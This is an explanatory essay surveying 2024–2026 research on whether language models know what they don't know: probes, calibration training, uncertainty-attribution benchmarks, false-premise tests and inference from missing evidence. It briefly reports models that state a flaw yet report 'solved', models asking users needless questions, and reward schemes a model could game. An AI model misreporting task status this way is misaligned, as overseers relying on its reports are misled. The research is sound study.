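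Against a chance level of 50%, the probes' average accuracy was 63% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85% for one with 14 billion and practically 100% for one with 30 billion. The six directions were nearly at right angles to one another, so they don't all represent a single signal that someone has changed the prompt. Probes trained on mathematics and academic questions also worked on short factual questions, averaging 81% accuracy for the Qwen models.

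But these labels record what was written in the prompt. The model's real ability was the same under both openings, and nobody compared the direction with which questions the model got right or wrong. In the 30-billion model, the effort probe was already perfect after the first layer and the capability probe was 90% accurate, which suggests that both were largely detecting the wording. The transfer test used the same openings with new questions, so a probe that only recognised the openings would have passed. The layer-by-layer accuracies for the two largest models are also puzzling, because they are all multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if each test set had held only seven examples.

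The steering results are more interesting but rest on only 16 school mathematics questions. In the 14-billion-parameter model, moving the activations along the capability direction raised accuracy from 25% to 44%, or from four right answers with the direction suppressed to seven with it strengthened. The model got six right with no steering, so strengthening the direction gained only one question. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 88% to 81%, also a difference of one question. Steering that model for effort shortened its answers from 680 words to 491, a much clearer effect than the accompanying rise in accuracy from 81% to 88%, which was again one question.

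The experiments suggest only that models represent how a prompt describes them, and that changing this representation can change their style and perhaps their accuracy. This could still matter to a developer whose hidden instructions call the model an expert. Showing self-assessment would require labels based on the model's own successes and failures under identical instructions. The study also illustrates why a probe alone isn't enough to show that a representation affects behavior. The direction for audience expertise was easy to read in the 14- and 30-billion-parameter models, but steering along it had almost no effect on them.

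### Whether training adds a signal or connects one

If a model already has information about its own knowledge, further training might improve that information or merely teach the model to express it. A weak signal does seem to exist before that training. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they could answer a question and measured the probability of "yes" before the model generated a word. They also calculated what that probability would be at earlier layers and earlier tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that best separated the mathematics problems the model could solve from those it couldn't came from before the final layer and the final token.

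Combining readings from several places in the model gave a score that required no training but was weak on factual questions. For Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion weights, the score's AUROC (0.5 is chance) was about 0.65 on trivia and 0.61 on science questions. The "yes" probability at the final layer alone had almost the same AUROC.

Two studies presented at ICML in 2026 examine whether models use such signals across tasks. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* looks for internal directions that track the uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities, and tests whether its confidence-related behaviour relies on a common signal or on shortcuts specific to each task. It concludes that the model reuses a common signal. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* proposes that Llama 3.1 8B already has a weak ability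 to evaluate its answers, and that training teaches it to use this ability when reporting confidence and delegating. If so, the model's self-evaluation should track its uncertainty even before training, and what it learns in one format should carry over to the other.

Ferrando and colleagues' finding about base and chat models is consistent with this account. But if the existing signal carries only familiarity, connecting it better to the model's words will still produce only fluent reports of familiarity.

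### Learning to predict one's own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models learn when researchers train them to predict their own success. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to estimate its accuracy, defined as the probability it would assign to the right option. The training and test questions came from different topics.

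The untrained models' stated estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the estimates after training came from a probe on the model's activations rather than from stated numbers. A probe fitted to the untrained models would have shown how much of the gain came from using a better source. The training also left the adjusted copies unable to answer the questions, so each could only estimate how well the original model would do.

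The researchers then checked whether confidence followed accuracy or something else, which they call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is high when they are spread out, and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it's wrong.

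For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, trained confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on questions the model reliably got right, but also on many it reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options, although the model did worse than that whenever it kept choosing the same wrong option. The pattern reversed in arithmetic, where confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

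The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test questions fell between kinds the models had practised in difficulty, whereas a medical test topic such as ophthalmology was new. When models trained on arithmetic judged science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency instead. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training material, the closer confidence came to consistency.

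Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. The consistency signal appeared early in training and carried over between subjects. A probe could also detect it in the middle of the network, so it was not simply a copy of the final output. They liken accuracy tracking to a third person's knowledge, because the model has learned from its record that it does badly on certain kinds of question, as a regular user might.

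This complicates the sceptical results on self-knowledge. The part of trained confidence that generalises does depend on the model's own state, but it can't distinguish firm true beliefs from firm false ones. Feedback can correct this, but in these experiments the correction extended only to closely related questions. For example, a model trained with feedback on cardiology questions would probably not learn that it is confidently wrong about folk remedies.

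The models were small and answered without written reasoning, so a stronger model with time to check its facts might catch more of these errors. Yax and colleagues cite evidence that people's confidence in perceptual judgements also follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

### Evolution and metacognitive rewards

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions and report whether they know the answers. They used an evolution strategy, in which software makes many copies of a model and adds random noise to each copy's weights. Each copy answers trivia questions and, in separate conversations, answers yes or no when asked whether it knows the answers. The software scores the copies, moves the original's weights towards those of the copies that did best, and repeats the process.

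A copy gets one point for a right answer and another if its report matches the answer, meaning a yes with a right answer or a no with a wrong one. If only the match counted, a model could get full marks by answering everything wrongly and always saying no. The point for a right answer removes this incentive.

The table gives the type 2 d′ of the yes-or-no reports (0 is chance) and the models' accuracy on the trivia questions.

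| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

In the smallest model, d′ rose while accuracy fell slightly, so the improvement isn't a by-product of better answers. Three much larger models from late 2025 had d′ values between 0.68 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 0.95 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Even a d′ of about 1 leaves many errors. The published rates imply that the trained 3-billion-parameter model said yes to about 70% of the questions it got right and 31% of those it got wrong, compared with 23% and 15% before training.

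Training also made the models better at deciding when to answer. Park and colleagues gave them a single instruction they had not practised, to answer or say "I don't know". The 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly, or declined a question it could not answer, 60% of the time before training and 78% after. Most of the improvement came from a small share of the weight changes. Applying only the largest tenth of them to the smallest model raised its d′ from 0.20 to 0.75. This might mean that a particular part of the network handles self-assessment, or that the other changes were mostly noise from the random search.

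Park and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the test of giving a model a new fact and checking whether its report changes. They trained the smallest model on half of a set of questions about fictional events, and it then answered about half of the set correctly. Next, they applied the evolution strategy using only ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had never practised reporting whether it knew these answers.

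The researchers used invented facts to rule out familiarity from pretraining, but these don't rule out familiarity from the new training. The model had practised on the same questions, so it could have said yes to those it recognised without checking whether the answer was available. A stronger test would train a model on plenty of text about an invented person, leaving out one fact, and then ask for that fact. Although the yes-or-no reports became more informative, the share that matched the outcome fell from 54% to 49% because the model's threshold for saying yes was in the wrong place.

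In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted something different, which was for a model's stated confidence to match its internal confidence. They call this faithful calibration. They estimated internal confidence from how often the model's sampled answers agree, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is faithful if it says it is very sure.

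In their method, a model writes several responses with a confidence score for each sentence, and then predicts how many of its scores are faithful. If F_pred is the predicted share and F_gold the measured one, the quality of the self-judgement is

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

Suppose three of four scores are faithful and the model predicted two. Then Z is 1 − (0.5 − 0.75)², or about 0.94. Training strengthens responses that are more faithful than average, and the method multiplies the faithfulness part of the reward by 1 + Z. Among equally faithful responses, those the model judged more accurately therefore count for more. The method also gives smaller rewards for right answers and for confidence that matches accuracy, which discourage the model from sacrificing either to become more faithful.

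The researchers trained the models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. With the same reinforcement learning but no multiplier, Llama reached 0.77 and Qwen 0.51, so Qwen improved only when training used the self-judgements. With prompts designed to encourage faithful answers, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The researchers add that better self-assessment of this kind is not the same as broad metacognitive awareness.

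The choice of target matters most when a model is consistently wrong. Suppose a model has learned a popular misconception and answers in ten samples out of ten that the fever plant works, although good trials have found no effect. A statement of 95% confidence would earn the main reward for faithfulness, though the smaller reward for matching accuracy would count against it. Park and colleagues' scheme would give no reward for a yes, so it discourages the error directly, but only on questions whose answers the trainers already have. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that this training would not generalize far beyond the topics it covered.

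Faithful reports would still be an improvement for many users, who would at least learn when a model gives a different answer each time. But these methods train a model to produce a number or a yes or no. It could do well on all of them without distinguishing between lacking one detail about a well-documented plant and having almost no information about a plant.

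## Telling one kind of ignorance from another

A model may have no good answer to a question for at least four reasons:

- The question is ambiguous. Its wording fits several questions with different answers, or leaves out something that the answer depends on. "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two right answers, because Arthur Meighen replaced Robert Borden in July of that year.
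- The question has an answer that this model lacks. On a leap day before 2008, an editor removed a joke from Wikipedia's article on dragons. The article's history should show which joke it was, but a model is unlikely to have learned it.
- Nobody yet knows the answer. If no one has studied the fever plant, it either lowers fever or doesn't, but no person or document can settle which.
- The question rests on a false premise. "Which trial showed that the plant cures malaria?" has no answer if there was no such trial. The only thing to know is that the premise is false.

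Ambiguity and false premises are faults in the question, so they are the same for every model. Gaps in knowledge differ from model to model. Whether anybody knows the answer can change over time. If researchers publish a trial of the fever plant next year, the question will no longer be open, but today's models still won't know the result. These reasons can occur together, as when two plants share a local name and the model knows nothing about either.

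### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians and engineers have long used a simpler division between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. More data or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty. The boundary depends on how one describes the situation. A coin toss is the usual example of aleatoric uncertainty, but as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance, and the same uncertainty would then be epistemic.

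The four reasons fit this division badly. Researchers, including Chen and colleagues, usually count ambiguous questions as aleatoric, because training can't reveal which plant a user means. But the user can remove the uncertainty by answering one question, so it is hardly irreducible. Uncertainty about an open question is epistemic by definition, yet training a model on every existing document would not resolve it. A question with a false premise belongs in neither category, because a well-informed model would be certain that the trial never took place.

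Language models also have sources of uncertainty that the division wasn't designed to cover. Liu, Chen and colleagues consider the two categories insufficient for these models and note that training text may contradict itself. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) adds the random choice of words during generation, which can produce a wrong answer to a question the model otherwise gets right.

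Researchers don't agree on what epistemic uncertainty is, either. Suppose the evidence leaves only two theories of the fever plant, that it always works or that it never does. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, describes definitions that conflict in such cases. Epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if it means disagreement between the remaining theories, but low if it depends on how many remain.

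### UA-Bench

In *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues replaced the old terms with two practical ones. Data uncertainty means that a question has no single objective answer, because it is ambiguous or lacks needed information. Model uncertainty means that the question has such an answer, but the model can't reach it without outside help. The right response to data uncertainty is usually to ask the user, and the right response to model uncertainty is to use a tool.

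Their benchmark, UA-Bench, presented at the ACL 2026 conference, has over 3,500 questions from six datasets. The answerable knowledge questions normally require a web search or a set of documents, and the models had neither. The answerable reasoning questions are olympiad mathematics problems. The unanswerable questions include speculative ones, such as what people born deaf hear when they think, and mathematics problems with a necessary condition removed. A model reasons step by step and then gives either an answer or one of two labels, "data uncertain" or "model uncertain".

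If a model fails an answerable question, the correct label for that question is "model uncertain". No question has this label in advance, so the correct labels differ between models. This is an improvement on earlier tests that sorted questions into fixed types.

The scoring uses two groups of questions, the unanswerable ones and the answerable ones that the model failed. For each label, let t be the share of the right group that received the label and f the share of the other group that received it by mistake. Ren and colleagues combine precision and recall in an F1 score, and their formulas simplify to

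F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f)

Suppose a model labels 80% of the unanswerable questions "data uncertain" and 10% "model uncertain". It labels 40% of the questions it failed "data uncertain" and 20% "model uncertain", and answers the other 40% wrongly. Its data-uncertainty score is 1.6/2.2, or about 73%, and its model-uncertainty score is 0.4/1.3, or about 31%.

The table gives the results for some of the 18 models, in per cent. "Thinking" marks models that reason at length before answering.

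| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: data uncertainty | Knowledge: model uncertainty | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: data uncertainty | Reasoning: model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 38.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 69.8 | 4.0 | 53.9 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
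| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 14.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 mini (thinking) | 2.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models recognise flawed questions reasonably well but are much worse at recognising their own limits. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model on both kinds of task, scored 72.0 on data uncertainty and 29.0 on model uncertainty for knowledge questions.

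The data-uncertainty scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that labelled every question "data uncertain" would score 66.7 (t = 1, f = 1). On knowledge questions, no model beat that by more than 12 points. A low model-uncertainty score is also hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash might behave like the model in the worked example, which often mistakes its own ignorance for a fault in the question. But a model that never used the wrong label would get the same two scores if it flagged 56% of the unanswerable questions and 17% of its own failures, and guessed on the rest. The scores therefore don't show whether Gemini 3 Flash needs to attribute its uncertainty better or guess less.

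Ren and colleagues did find wrong attributions when they read the models' reasoning. Models called the question about the dragon joke "vague" or "unverifiable", although it is definite. They also made the opposite mistake with a problem that lacks necessary information. It gives Marissa's chocolate output as a fraction of Ruiz's, with no figure for either, and asks how much they made together in 12 hours. Models introduced symbols for the missing quantities, got stuck and blamed their own inability.

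The thinking variant of Qwen3-235B has a model-uncertainty score of 0.0 on the olympiad problems. It failed a fifth of them, about as many as the ordinary variant, but almost never attributed these failures to itself. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning teaches a model to expect that every problem has a solution, so that when it fails, it faults the question. Other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-5 mini also reasons at length and had the highest model-uncertainty score on these problems, and thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score on knowledge questions from 4.0 to 35.6. A model that expects every problem to have a solution also seems more likely to give a wrong answer than to declare the problem faulty.

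### Training a model to give the right reason

To improve attribution, Ren and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on 5,000 mathematics problems. They left about 57% of the problems unchanged and had another model rewrite the rest, either by removing a necessary condition or by making the problem extremely hard. A right answer or a correct label earned 1 point. The label "model uncertain" on a problem the model was supposed to solve earned 0, and any other response lost 1 point.

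Model-uncertainty scores on reasoning questions rose from 23.3 to 53.5 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 18.7 to 60.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy. Scores on knowledge questions, which the training didn't include, also rose, from 7.6 to 20.7 for the smaller model and from 35.6 to 54.1 for the larger. For comparison, the researchers gave the smaller model ordinary reinforcement learning on answerable problems only, and its data-uncertainty score on reasoning questions fell from 68.6 to 21.4. This drop supports their account of reasoning models better than the results from the thinking variants do.

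It isn't clear that the trained models learned about their own limits. The training data labelled every problem that had been made extremely hard "model uncertain", whether or not the model could solve it. The models could therefore have learned to recognise problems that look hard, which is the shared difficulty signal that Moran and Whiting found. Their improvement on knowledge questions suggests that they learned something broader than how to recognise hard mathematics, perhaps just a greater willingness to use the label.

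The labels are a problem for the benchmark too. The prompt tells a model to choose "model uncertain" if the question has a single correct answer in principle, and "data uncertain" only if its wording is ambiguous or incomplete. An open question fits neither description, since its wording is fine and no tool would help. UA-Bench treats all its unanswerable questions as data uncertainty, but some come from a dataset that includes questions without scientific consensus, so a model that followed the instructions literally would sometimes lose points. The benchmark also has no label for questions with a false premise. Ren and colleagues left out questions that are both flawed and too hard for the model. The newest system they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, is about a year old.

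### Whether models fault the question too readily

In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) present ConfuseBench, a benchmark of 650 cases in which a model lacks a document it needs, has the right documents but can't work out the answer, or faces an ambiguous question. The model chooses whether to search, reason further or ask the user. They found that models have a strong tendency to treat questions as ambiguous.

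Llama 3 70B made the right choice in 97% of the ambiguous cases, 12% of those with missing documents and 2% of those beyond its ability. For GPT-4o, the figures were 76%, 19% and 20%. The best of six models was right 55% of the time, while always asking the user would have been right 38% of the time. Models did worse when given irrelevant documents. For example, a model given a clear request for yoga classes in New York and text about classes in London might ask whether the user meant London.

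Liu, Peng and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance to admit limited ability, but the models only chose an action and didn't state a reason. A model may ask the user for help without having judged the question ambiguous, and deciding to reason further isn't an admission of limited ability. The results still show a problem, because these models would have annoyed their users with needless questions.

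Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested much newer models on false premises. They wrote two versions of each of 30 mechanics problems, one that can be solved and one in which a single altered fact makes the situation impossible. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge reads 2.84 mm downward. The models had to end their answers with "solved" or "cannot solve", and nothing warned them that a problem might be flawed.

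Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Across 13 of the 14 models, 275 of the 279 rejections named the actual flaw, so these models weren't just refusing hard problems. The other model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too difficult to do by hand. It missed flaws by attributing every rejection to its own limits, the reverse of what Liu, Peng and colleagues describe.

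Three other recent models (Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) missed a total of 12 impossible problems. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, but in 11 it then solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". Software that read only the status would not detect the flaw. Yang and Wang later gave four models the option "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked them to explain the defect. Rejections rose significantly in three of the four models, but three of the four also solved fewer valid problems. The available labels evidently affect how a model reports a reason, which is further cause for caution about UA-Bench.

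A model can find the fault in the beam problem by calculation, but to reject the question about a malaria trial, it has to know that there was no such trial. Models do worse on questions of this second kind. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that even with reasoning enabled, models failed to challenge 37–70% of false claims when the user's wording presupposed them most strongly. In a sample of 240 failures by two open models, the written reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases, but the model still supported the claim.

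*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tests models with 3,000 questions that cover invented things, obscure but real things, events after a model's training, and facts missing from a supplied document. Composite scores for 14 models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. But abstaining or hedging earns the same credit for restraint in every category, so a model could do well without distinguishing a plant that doesn't exist from one it has never learned about.

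### Working out the reason from outside the model

Researchers can study a model's behaviour to find out why it is uncertain, instead of asking it. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers varied widely. A second model then read the ten answers and judged whether they differed because the question was ambiguous, the first model lacked knowledge, or both. For instance, when the first model was asked who was Canada's prime minister in 1920, some answers named Meighen and mentioned that he took office in July, while others named Borden and mentioned that he left office then. These answers agree on the facts and differ only because "in 1920" can be read in more than one way.

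The researchers had no correct labels to check these judgements against, so they clarified each question and measured how far the disagreement fell. For Llama 3 8B on one set of trivia questions, it fell by 37% when the problem had been diagnosed as ambiguity and by 24% when it had been diagnosed as missing knowledge. Clarification was expected to help more with ambiguity, and it did, but the gap is modest. For GPT-3.5 on science questions, the reductions were 28% and 24%.

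The second model also named the missing fact, which the researchers looked up and added to the question. On difficult physics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy then rose from 30% to 72%. The extra text helped, but a search for the question itself might have found text that was just as useful. The method also skips any question to which a model gives the same wrong answer ten times. It has no category for open questions, so if asked about a plant nobody has studied, it would presumably diagnose missing knowledge and send the user on a futile search. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested many existing measures of uncertainty on questions with known sources of uncertainty and found that none worked reliably for all of them.

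In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) examined the internal states of small models. Only "Sweden" correctly completes "Vänern is the largest lake in", so a model that is uncertain about the next word lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Many words could follow "Vänern is", so uncertainty there is appropriate (aleatoric uncertainty). To label such cases automatically, the researchers found words that a small model was uncertain about and checked whether a much larger model was uncertain too. They treated the small model's uncertainty as epistemic if the larger model was nearly certain, and as roughly aleatoric if the larger model was just as uncertain.

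They then trained a probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone. With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.93 on Wikipedia articles and between 0.79 and 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary debates and question-and-answer forums. A rule based on how uncertain the small model was scored 0.54 on Wikipedia, because the researchers had selected words with similar uncertainty. These figures exclude borderline cases. With those included, the probe was right about 75% of the time.

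Another test needed no training. The researchers put one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt, as if it came from another document, and checked whether the model repeated it. A model that lacks a fact should be more likely to repeat the guess than one that has learned that many words would fit. The test's AUROC was about 0.7 for the smallest LLaMA model but close to chance for Pythia, another model family.

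The probe results suggest that a model's activations contain information about whether a text has one right continuation, not just how difficult it is to predict, even when the model doesn't know the continuation. But "knowable" means only that a larger model was certain. If neither model had learned the result of the one trial of the fever plant, the method would classify that result as unpredictable, just as it would a roll of the dice or the result of a trial that nobody has run.

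### Asking a model to describe the gap

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, trained a model to describe what it is missing. Instead of an answer, the model writes a "certificate" with four fields: the gap between two areas of knowledge, the concepts it would need, a search query, and its confidence that it doesn't know. The model, Qwen3-14B, first produced 7,347 questions by combining pairs from different fields, such as biology and economics. Sahoo then trained it with the reward

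R = 0.5 × overlap + 0.3 × min(1, concepts / 3) + 0.2 × format

"Overlap" measures how many words the search query shares with a reference list of concepts, "concepts" is the number of concepts listed, and "format" is 1 if software can read the certificate. An unreadable certificate scores zero.

On 735 new questions, 99.46% of the certificates were readable and their average specificity was 0.967 out of 1. But specificity is also just a count, so any four concepts get the maximum score, even if they are irrelevant. In a comparison on 100 questions, training raised the average overlap with the reference concepts from 0.0421 to 0.0436, and the overlap increased on only 27 questions. A separate classifier, meant to distinguish these questions from familiar ones and merely hard ones, was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

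A model can write a convincing certificate describing a gap in its knowledge even for a question it can answer. The certificate's detail, which a confidence score lacks, is therefore not strong evidence that the model is aware of a gap. For "Does paracetamol lower fever?", a model could list prostaglandins, dosage, liver metabolism and trial design, and propose a sensible search. Sahoo scored certificates only on questions that the model supposedly could not answer, so a model that wrote one for every question would have done just as well.

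A certificate should count as awareness only if its content depends on what the model lacks. Researchers could include questions that the model answers correctly and check whether it still writes certificates for them. They could also supply one of the listed concepts and check whether the next certificate omits it and whether the answer improves. A certificate that fails these tests might still be useful as a plan for researching the topic, since a good search query helps regardless of its source, but it would not be evidence that the model knows its own gaps.

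### Open questions and settled ones

To tell a user that nobody knows whether the fever plant works, a model has to judge what people know as well as what it knows itself. Several recent benchmarks measure similar abilities, but none measures this one.

*GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models can read biomedical and environmental texts and pick out what researchers don't yet know. The best model's F1 score on passages about biodiversity was 0.83. This is a reading skill, since many of the passages contain phrases such as "remains unknown". *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) makes the distinction needed in the fever plant example. Its possible answers include "No Difference", for a treatment that did no better than the alternative, and "Insufficient Data". But there too the models judge specified evidence rather than drawing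 on what they remember of a field.

Mathematics has the best-documented open questions, and benchmarks there mostly reward solving them. *UQ* (2025), a collection of unsolved questions, instructs its judge to reject a reply that merely calls the problem open. That makes sense in a test of problem-solving, but it creates the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The prompt in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does accept "unresolved" as a verdict, and it tells the model to report whether the literature has already settled the conjecture. But "unresolved" describes how the model's attempt ended. A model would have to give the same verdict on a conjecture that someone else had already proved if it neither found that proof nor produced its own.

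A model's knowledge of which math problems are open also goes out of date, and in 2026 it did so quickly. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) reports that AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July and disproved the Jacobian conjecture later that month. A model whose training ended in June would call the last two open, which would match its training text but be wrong. Without a search, the best it could do is date its claim, as *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) does in stating that nobody had a proof of any of its 68 conjectures as of August 2026.

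Even specialists find it hard to keep track of which problems are still open. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 12,151 research problems, mostly in mathematics. They marked 46% as "unassessed" because the sources made no current claim about their status. The label "open" records what a source stated on a certain date. When the team rechecked an early version of their test set, they found that four problems listed as open had since been solved, and that one listed as newly solved already had an answer in older literature.

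Yao and colleagues tested whether models could solve the problems, and removed any lines that revealed a problem's status. Their collection could also be used to test whether models know which problems are open. It includes 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 but have since been solved, with the dates of their solutions, and 90 that are still open. Researchers could ask a model without a search tool which problems are open, and compare its answers with what was open when its training ended. Then they could let it search and see whether it corrects itself. A model that called every famous conjecture open would do well on the first part and badly on the second.

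A similar test for medicine would take more work. Mathematicians publish lists of open problems, so a model could usually have read that a conjecture is unproved. If nobody has studied a plant, there may be no text that says so, and a model would have to infer that a question about the plant is open from having seen no answer.

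## When missing information counts as evidence

When a model has seen no answer to a question, it sometimes has good reason to conclude that there is none. A model that has never seen a mention of a volcano in Denmark can conclude that Denmark has no volcanoes, because geologists would have described one and many other texts would mention it. If it has never seen a mention of a trial of the fever plant, it can conclude much less. A missing record is evidence against a claim only to the extent that, if the claim were true, people would have recorded it and the model would have learned it.

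### How much silence is worth

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, before anyone looks for a record of it. Let c be coverage, here the probability that the model would have a record of the claim if it were true. If false claims never leave records, then

P(true | silence) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the probability that the claim is true and left no record. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the claim is false, since a false claim is certain to leave no record.

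Suppose a model is asked about 1,000 claims, half of them true, so that p = 0.5. With coverage of 0.95, it has records of 475 of the true claims. It has none for the other 25 or for the 500 false ones, so a claim without a record has a 25 in 525, or about 5%, chance of being true. With coverage of 0.10, it has records of only 50 true claims, and the chance rises to 450 in 950, or about 47%. The model finds no record in either case, so it can't choose between 5% and 47% without an estimate of its own coverage. If it used 0.95 when the real figure was 0.10, it would give 5% confidence to claims that are true almost half the time.

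The chatbot's 30% for the fever plant could be a guess at how often folk remedies work. If so, finding no record that this one works should lower it to 2% when coverage is 0.95, but only to 28% when coverage is 0.10.

Coverage is usually lower than it seems because a fact has to pass through five steps. Someone has to observe it and write it down, the text has to enter the training data, and the model has to learn the fact and then recall it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, coverage is only about 33%. Models can fail to recall many of the facts they have learned, as Calderon and colleagues found even for facts from Wikipedia.

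The formula also assumes that only a true claim would leave a record. That is reasonable for "someone has run a trial of this plant", but not for "this plant lowers fever", because a journal might have published the trial whatever its result. Let d be the probability that a false claim would have left a record, such as a report that the plant failed. The last term of the denominator then becomes (1 − p)(1 − d). If c and d are equal, the factors (1 − c) and (1 − d) cancel, and the probability stays at p however good the coverage is. The absence of a record is then evidence that nobody ran a trial, but not about whether the plant works.

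Statisticians reach the same point from the study of incomplete data. In 1976 Donald Rubin set out when an analyst can ignore the reason that values are missing. Imagine a table of remedy trials in which some results are blank:

- A flood destroyed some of the files. The blanks have nothing to do with the results or with anything else in the table, so the data are missing completely at random.
- Hospitals in one region seldom filed results, good or bad, and the table lists each trial's region. The data are missing at random, which means that the blanks depend only on things the analyst can see. Among trials from the same region, a blank is no sign of failure.
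- Hospitals filed their successes and dropped their failures. The data are missing not at random, and a blank probably stands for a failure.

A blank is evidence about the result only when c and d differ, that is, when the data are missing not at random. The analyst can't normally tell from the table whether hospitals dropped their failures, because the missing values are the ones that would show it. A language model is in an even worse position, because its training text has no blank cells to mark what is missing.

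### How people judge what they would have known

People draw conclusions from gaps in their own memories. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, describe a man who was certain he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon because "it's not something that one would forget." He would have been less certain about a minor diplomat. Collins, Warnock and colleagues had earlier proposed this as a general form of reasoning, the lack-of-knowledge inference, in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*.

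To test it, Gentner and Collins gave 14 students short scenarios and asked them to rate how likely an event was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one, a niece had seen an oriole and a starling, and the students judged whether she had also seen a robin. In another version, she could not remember ever seeing a robin, and the students judged whether she had seen one and forgotten. Some scenarios used a less memorable target, such as a wren. The niece knew a lot about birds in some scenarios and very little in others.

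The average rating was 1.26 without information about the person's memory, and −0.78 when the person could not remember the event. An expert's failure to remember lowered the rating much more (to −1.46) than a novice's did (to −0.10). Ratings also fell further for memorable events, from 2.39 to −0.97, than for less memorable ones, from 0.12 to −0.59.

The formula predicts this pattern if expertise and memorability both raise c. Suppose the niece has an 80% chance of having seen a robin and would remember it 95% of the time, but has a 50% chance of having seen a wren and would remember it half the time. If she remembers neither, the probability that she saw a robin falls from 80% to 17%, which is lower than the probability that she saw a wren, which falls from 50% to 33%.

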